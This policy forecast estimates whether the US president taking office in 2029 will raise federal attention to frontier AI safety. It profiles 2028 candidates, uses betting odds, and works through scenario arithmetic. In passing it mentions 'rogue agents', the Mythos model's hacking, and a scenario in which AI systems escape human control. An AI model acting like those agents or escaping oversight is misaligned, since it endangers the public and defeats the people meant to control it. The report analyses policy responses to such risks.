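By December 2026 the government had access to unreleased models from more developers than ever, and Congress was more interested in frontier AI safety than ever. But federal law still placed no general duties on developers, and the testing centre's regular budget was the same as in 2024.

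### What a signature could end

A new president who wanted to pay less attention to frontier AI safety would meet few obstacles. Trump created Order 14409 and the Super Intelligence Force, and a successor can revoke the order and disband the force on the first day. A new commerce secretary could cancel the testing agreements or leave the centre without a director. The president could also stop asking the companies about the Accord, without needing to cancel it.

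Congress controls the rest. A president can spend the centre's money slowly but can't easily redirect it, and has no say over hearings. State laws would stay in force after a revocation, and some of the agencies' work, such as the NSA's benchmarks, would also survive.

A president who wanted more attention to frontier AI safety could also cause a gap by accident. Trump revoked nearly two-thirds of Biden's orders in a year. A Democrat who revoked Trump's orders at that rate could revoke Order 14409 along with dozens of others before anyone had written a replacement. After Trump revoked Biden's AI order, more than 16 months passed before another executive order assigned agencies work on severe risks from frontier models.

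### Vance and the Republican field

JD Vance has said more about AI than any other leading Republican contender, and he has mostly argued against regulating it. In Paris in February 2025 he set out four priorities: maintaining American leadership, resisting excessive regulation, keeping AI free of ideological censorship, and benefiting workers. He also said AI would never replace human beings. When the heads of AI companies asked for government oversight in September 2026, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*). Lau and colleagues report that in November he and Trump pressed Nvidia's directors to bring back Jensen Huang.

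Vance knows the arguments about loss of control. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control. When Douthat asked whether the US should pause if that seemed likely, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. His uncertainty suggests that he could change course as president, particularly if talks with China went well.

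His newest worry about AI is economic. In a speech at Samford University in early December, he warned that unregulated AI could create huge inequality and turn Americans into "wage slaves", according to Sky News Arabia's *دون إعلان ترشحه.. فانس يرسم ملامح خلافة ترامب*. A president with that concern might regulate how employers use AI without addressing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

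Marco Rubio has less of a record on AI, mainly his name on the AI Action Plan and his years as a China hawk in the Senate. He would probably keep testing models for weapons risks as a national security measure, but he has no well-known position on whether developers should have to take part.

The position of Ron DeSantis, Florida's governor, is less clear. In December 2025 he proposed an "AI bill of rights" for his state, mostly about children, consumers and data centres, and he has opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws. As president, he might do little at the federal level but let states regulate AI themselves, which would protect California's and New York's frontier AI laws.

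Ted Cruz has the clearest record against new rules. Besides his work on the moratorium on state laws, he introduced a bill in September 2025 that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from existing federal regulations. In November, traders on Kalshi, a betting exchange, gave him an 86 per cent chance of running, according to Blaze Media's *Who's running in 2028?* (2026). The article doesn't list Josh Hawley, the Republican with the strongest record in favour of compulsory testing.

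### Newsom and the Democratic field

Gavin Newsom is the only leading contender who has had to decide whether to sign a frontier safety bill. In September 2024 he vetoed one that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a milder law that relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports.

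In September 2026, Newsom signed two more AI bills, then issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up California's new rules. Reports differ on what the order did about a "kill switch". *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) describes a law that already calls for one, while Politico, quoted in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026), reports that Newsom ordered officials to explore the idea. In either case, he now supported something close to the shutdown requirement in the bill he had vetoed. He also wants Congress to adopt California's framework, or at least treat it as a minimum.

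Newsom's record suggests he would regulate AI, but that he responds to pressure and prefers rules the industry will accept. He depends on Silicon Valley more than most governors do, for both tax revenue and political support.

Jon Ossoff, the Georgia senator who led the betting markets after the midterms, has made the broadest promises. At a rally in September, he said a capable president would send inspectors into frontier labs, prepare the country for bioterrorism, demand legislation and pursue an AI treaty. Inspections would go well beyond anything Biden did. But this was a campaign speech, and Ossoff has never run an agency or a state.

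Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, the congressman who represents Silicon Valley, are co-sponsors of the most drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced on 23 September. It would ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator was running, and create a cabinet department for AI. Ocasio-Cortez has also told her supporters that the "tech oligarchs themselves" are a bigger threat than robots. She could therefore focus on curbing the companies' wealth and power rather than on safety, although a tough regulator would help with both.

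Pete Buttigieg compared AI to nuclear power and aviation on *Meet the Press* and called for limits that officials could revise as often as every 30 days. Both industries need federal permission to operate, a requirement that the June order ruled out for AI. Khanna also wants a federal agency, with criminal penalties for releasing an uncertified model.

Kamala Harris has the most experience of federal AI policy. She met AI companies' leaders in 2023 and represented Biden at the British government's AI safety summit. In a London speech on that trip, she argued that harms such as discrimination and deepfakes can also feel existential to the people who suffer them. A Harris administration would probably rebuild Biden's broad programme, with frontier risk as one part.

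Among the governors, JB Pritzker called for immediate action by industry and Washington, and Illinois passed its frontier safety law while he was in office. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, gave a speech on what his state was doing about AI risk and conceded that states can't do enough alone. Wes Moore of Maryland focused more on workers and children. Senator Mark Kelly's main proposal is a trust fund that could retrain workers whose jobs AI threatens. The idea is serious but has little to do with severe risks.

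Data centres could also distract the administration from frontier AI safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Stokel-Walker, 42 per cent of registered voters said that limiting data centres was very important to them or their most important issue. A Democratic president could win credit by making data centres pay more for electricity and then run out of time for other AI policy.

Much of the Democratic interest is also recent. On 8 September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Within 24 hours at least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, responded by calling for regulation, including Pritzker, Kelly, Khanna and Senator Chris Murphy. Buttigieg and Ossoff spoke out the same week. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) describes Democrats with national ambitions as seizing on the alarm, and the midterms were eight weeks away.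 Sympathetic remarks by people around Trump in 2024 predicted very little. The Democrats' remarks deserve more weight because so many contenders made them in public and rivals can remind them of their promises in the primaries.

### Who is likely to win

Traders think a Democrat is more likely than a Republican to win the 2028 presidential election. On 15 June 2026, Democrats had a 58.5 per cent chance on Polymarket, another betting exchange, and Republicans 40.5 per cent, according to Cryptonewz's *Which party wins 2028 US Presidential Election?* (2026). An undated reading from Prediction Hunt puts the chances at 61 and 38.5 per cent.

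Both readings seem to predate the midterms, but later prices for individual candidates fit them fairly well. On Kalshi in mid-November, Ossoff had a 20 per cent chance of becoming president, Ocasio-Cortez 9.6 and Newsom 8.4, or 38 per cent together. Vance had 13 per cent, Rubio 9.4 and DeSantis 6.2, or about 29 together. The remaining third was spread over many other candidates, mostly Democrats according to Blaze Media. If Democrats held two-thirds of it, their total would be about 60 per cent.

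These prices are easy to overrate because relatively small sums can move thinly traded markets. Traders had staked about $3 billion on the 2028 presidential race by November, according to Pew Research Center's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026), but Polymarket's question about the winning party had attracted less than $2 million by June. The experts in The New York Sun's *Midterms Over, Presidential Hopefuls in Both Parties Begin Hinting at Announcement Plans* also warn that midterms predict presidential elections poorly. Democrats lost heavily in the 1994 and 2010 midterms but kept the White House two years later, although both times they had a sitting president on the ballot, which Republicans won't have in 2028.

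The nominees are even less certain. In a November Emerson College poll, five Democrats each had between 11 and 17 per cent, with Ossoff and Harris almost level, according to Womenzmag's *Jon Ossoff leading Kamala Harris to become Dems’ 2028 presidential candidate* (2026). Ossoff has promised to serve his full Senate term and may not run. Rubio led the Republicans by a wide margin in the same poll, with 44 per cent, but traders preferred Vance. He was still first on both exchanges on 4 November, the day after the midterms, although DeSantis had risen from under 5 per cent to as much as 19, according to Townhall's *Ron DeSantis Surges in Prediction Markets As 2028 Presidential Contender* (2026).

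The calculation below therefore uses 60 per cent for a Democrat and 40 for a Republican.

### Four scenarios

To make the forecast testable, we count attention as having risen if, in January 2030, more of the six measures are clearly above their December 2026 level than clearly below it. That date gives the new administration a year to act.

A grave incident in 2028, defined here by the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill as one that kills or injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, would change the odds. This report's own estimate is a 30 per cent chance that a frontier model helps cause such an incident that year. The attack on Hugging Face fell well short of the threshold. But NotPetya, malicious software that spread in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage without AI, and the models of 2028 will probably be much better at hacking than Mythos was.

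The chances that attention will rise in each of the four scenarios are also the author's own judgements, because the three handovers since 2017 are too few to estimate them from.

**If a Democrat takes office and there has been no grave incident, the chance of more attention to frontier AI safety is 80 per cent.** The new president could sign an order covering weapons, hacking and loss of control within months, and let the testing centre publish its results again. Proposals would be ready. Lau and colleagues report that one roadmap, from the business group Leadership Now Project, calls for compulsory incident reports and power to stop the release of catastrophically risky models. The other 20 per cent mostly reflects the risk of distraction. Health care, jobs or a foreign war could take up the first year, and the president might scrap the NSA's reviews because they were Trump's policy, without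 replacing them. Industry money could also discourage action. Leading the Future plans to spend again in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

**If a Democrat takes office after a grave incident, the chance of more attention to frontier AI safety is 95 per cent.** Almost any Democratic president would take office promising to prevent a repeat, and the public would expect new rules. Licensing, which Khanna and Buttigieg have suggested in some form, would become a realistic possibility. Officials in a hurry might write rules that cover little beyond that incident, but the measures of attention would still rise.

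**A Republican, with no grave incident: 50 per cent.** Vance or Rubio would probably keep the voluntary NSA reviews and resist new duties on developers. Attention could still rise, because it is low as of December 2026. There are no general duties to remove, and another $10 million would double the testing centre's regular budget. Congress might provide that money. On election night DeSantis wrote that Republicans were very unlikely to win Congress back in 2028 and might have no chance at the Senate until 2032. He had a reason to exaggerate his party's defeat under Trump, but a Democratic Senate in 2029 seems likely. However, a president who dislikes the reviews could let them lapse, and hardly anyone outside government would notice because the rules are secret.

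**If a Republican takes office after a grave incident, there is an 80 per cent chance that the new administration will pay more attention to frontier AI safety.** Mythos and the rogue agents led Trump to sign an order, negotiate the Accord and set up a task force, even though he opposed regulation and nobody had died. A disaster should have a stronger effect on a Republican successor, but the response would probably be narrow. After a cyberattack, the NSA would get more work, while biological risks and loss of control might get very little attention.

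### The sum

Each party's chance of a rise combines its two scenarios, with a 30 per cent chance of an incident:

- Democrat: 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.845
- Republican: 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.59

The overall chance is each party's chance of winning times its chance of a rise, added together:

P(rise) = 0.60 × 0.845 + 0.40 × 0.59 ≈ 0.74

So there is roughly a three in four chance that the federal government will be paying more attention to frontier AI safety in January 2030 than it was in December 2026. This estimate treats the incident and the election as independent. An incident in 2028 would probably hurt Republicans, who hold the White House, but if it cut their chance of winning from 40 to 30 per cent, the overall chance of more attention would rise by less than one percentage point.

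The inputs are uncertain, so the next table changes one at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Central value | Range tried | Overall chance of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins | 60% | 50–70% | 72–77% |
| Grave incident in 2028 | 30% | 10–60% | 70–81% |
| Rise under a Democrat, no incident | 80% | 60–95% | 66–81% |
| Rise under a Democrat, after an incident | 95% | 80–99% | 72–75% |
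| Rise under a Republican, no incident | 50% | 25–75% | 67–81% |
| Rise under a Republican, after an incident | 80% | 60–95% | 72–76% |

The total depends most on the estimates of what each party would do in a quiet year. If both estimates were at the bottom of their ranges, the total would be 59 per cent, and if both were at the top, it would be 88 per cent. The election odds matter less because the two parties are only about 25 points apart in the calculation, so raising the Democrats' chance of winning by ten points adds only two to three points to the total.

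Attention could rise through a larger budget, a permanent director and a few published tests, with no duties on developers, so the result doesn't imply confidence in any particular policy. A federal law that binds developers is considerably less likely than a rise in attention. Democrats who want one face an "uphill battle" even with their new majorities because legislation moves more slowly than AI, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

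### If attention is already high in 2028

People who ask whether a new president will pay more attention may be comparing the new president with Trump at the end of his term. That comparison gives a very different answer, because attention could rise a good deal before January 2029 if Congress passes a reporting law or Trump reacts to a disaster in 2028 much as he did to Mythos. His successor would then start from a higher level, with less room to raise it and more room to let it fall.

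The right-hand column repeats the exercise with December 2028 as the baseline. Its figures are the author's own as well.

| Scenario | Chance of the scenario | Rise since December 2026 | Rise since December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat, no incident | 42% | 80% | 70% |
| Democrat, after an incident | 18% | 95% | 55% |
| Republican, no incident | 28% | 50% | 30% |
| Republican, after an incident | 12% | 80% | 25% |
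| All four together | 100% | 74% | 51% |

Without an incident, a Democrat would still probably do more than Trump had, but some of the easy steps might already be complete. A Republican would mostly continue inherited policy, so a clear rise within a year is less likely than not. After an incident, the Trump administration would already have taken the emergency measures, and Downs's cycle suggests that public alarm would be fading by the time a successor had settled into office. A clear rise under a Democrat is still more likely than not in that case, because a Democrat might turn those measures into permanent rules.

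An incident therefore makes it more likely that AI safety will get more attention in 2030 than in 2026, but the new president is less likely to be responsible for the increase. Anyone who credits or blames the new administration for a change will need to check what happened in the previous administration's last year.

### If Trump leaves office early

Vance could also become president before 2029. Trump turned 80 in June 2026. According to official life tables, an American man of that age has roughly a 6 per cent chance of dying within a year, or about 12 per cent over the 25 months from December 2026 to the next inauguration. Presidents have excellent medical care, which lowers that risk, but the possibility of resignation or removal adds a little to Vance's chance. Removal would need votes from at least 11 Republican senators if every Democrat voted for it. The author puts Vance's overall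 chance of taking over early at about 10 per cent.

Vance would then inherit the same orders and voluntary agreements, with no election campaign in which to make promises about them. He would face a Democratic Congress and would probably keep Jay Clayton's task force, of which he is already a member. The change could be larger for the people around him. David Sacks got the June order delayed and shortened but lost the argument over it, and he might find a President Vance easier to persuade.

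If Vance became president before the 2028 election and then won it, no new president would take office in January 2029, and the comparison would be between two parts of his presidency.

### Signs to watch

| Date | Sign | What should move the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 February 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force's report | Up if it recommends compulsory incident reports and Trump backs them |
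| By 1 October 2027 | The testing centre's budget for fiscal 2028 | Up if Congress provides $20 million or more; down if the loan runs out and nothing replaces it |
| At any time | A permanent director for the centre | Up if a respected scientist takes the job and lasts a year |
| Before January 2029 | A federal law on frontier models | Strongly up, whoever wins |
| 2027 and 2028 | Twelve Democratic primary debates | Up if candidates commit themselves to specific measures |
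| Summer 2028 | The party platforms | Depends on what they promise to create or repeal |
| 7 November 2028 | The election | To about 85 per cent for a Democrat, or 59 for a Republican |
| November 2028 to January 2029 | The first appointments | Depends on who gets responsibility for AI |

The task force's report comes first, and Trump's reaction to it will be more informative than the text. If he asks Congress for a reporting law, Republicans who want to succeed him will find it harder to call the idea a Democratic plot. If he ignores the report, the estimated chance that attention rises under a Republican in a quiet year should probably drop from 50 per cent to about 40.

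A federal law would have the largest effect, because the next president couldn't revoke it. Even a narrow duty to report incidents would raise the measure of binding duties above zero. The chance of a rise under a Republican without an incident might then be 75 per cent instead of 50, which would raise the overall chance to about 81 per cent. On 3 December, senators on the Banking Committee questioned Huang, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, cited his conduct as proof that the industry can't police itself. The Nvidia scandal may help the case for regulation, but it could also delay a law, because chip exports could take up much of the time that Congress has for AI in 2027.

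The fiscal 2028 budget will be the best check on Democratic promises. Congress can easily afford $20 million. If the new majority leaves the centre's funding at $10 million, speeches about frontier risk by its members and by the Democratic contenders who sit in Congress will deserve less weight.

Promises in the 2028 platforms will be more informative if they are specific, for example if they include a date or a number. The Republicans' 2024 pledge to repeal Biden's order was a reliable guide because it was specific. A Democratic promise of "safe AI" would reveal very little, but a promise to put the centre into law and publish the NSA's rules would raise the estimate by several points. A Republican promise to end pre-release reviews would lower it by several points.

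Appointments will be the last useful evidence before inauguration. The commerce secretary matters most for the testing centre, the national security adviser for the NSA's reviews, and the science adviser for the drafting of new orders. The most relevant part of each appointee's record is whether they have ever had to say no to an AI company.
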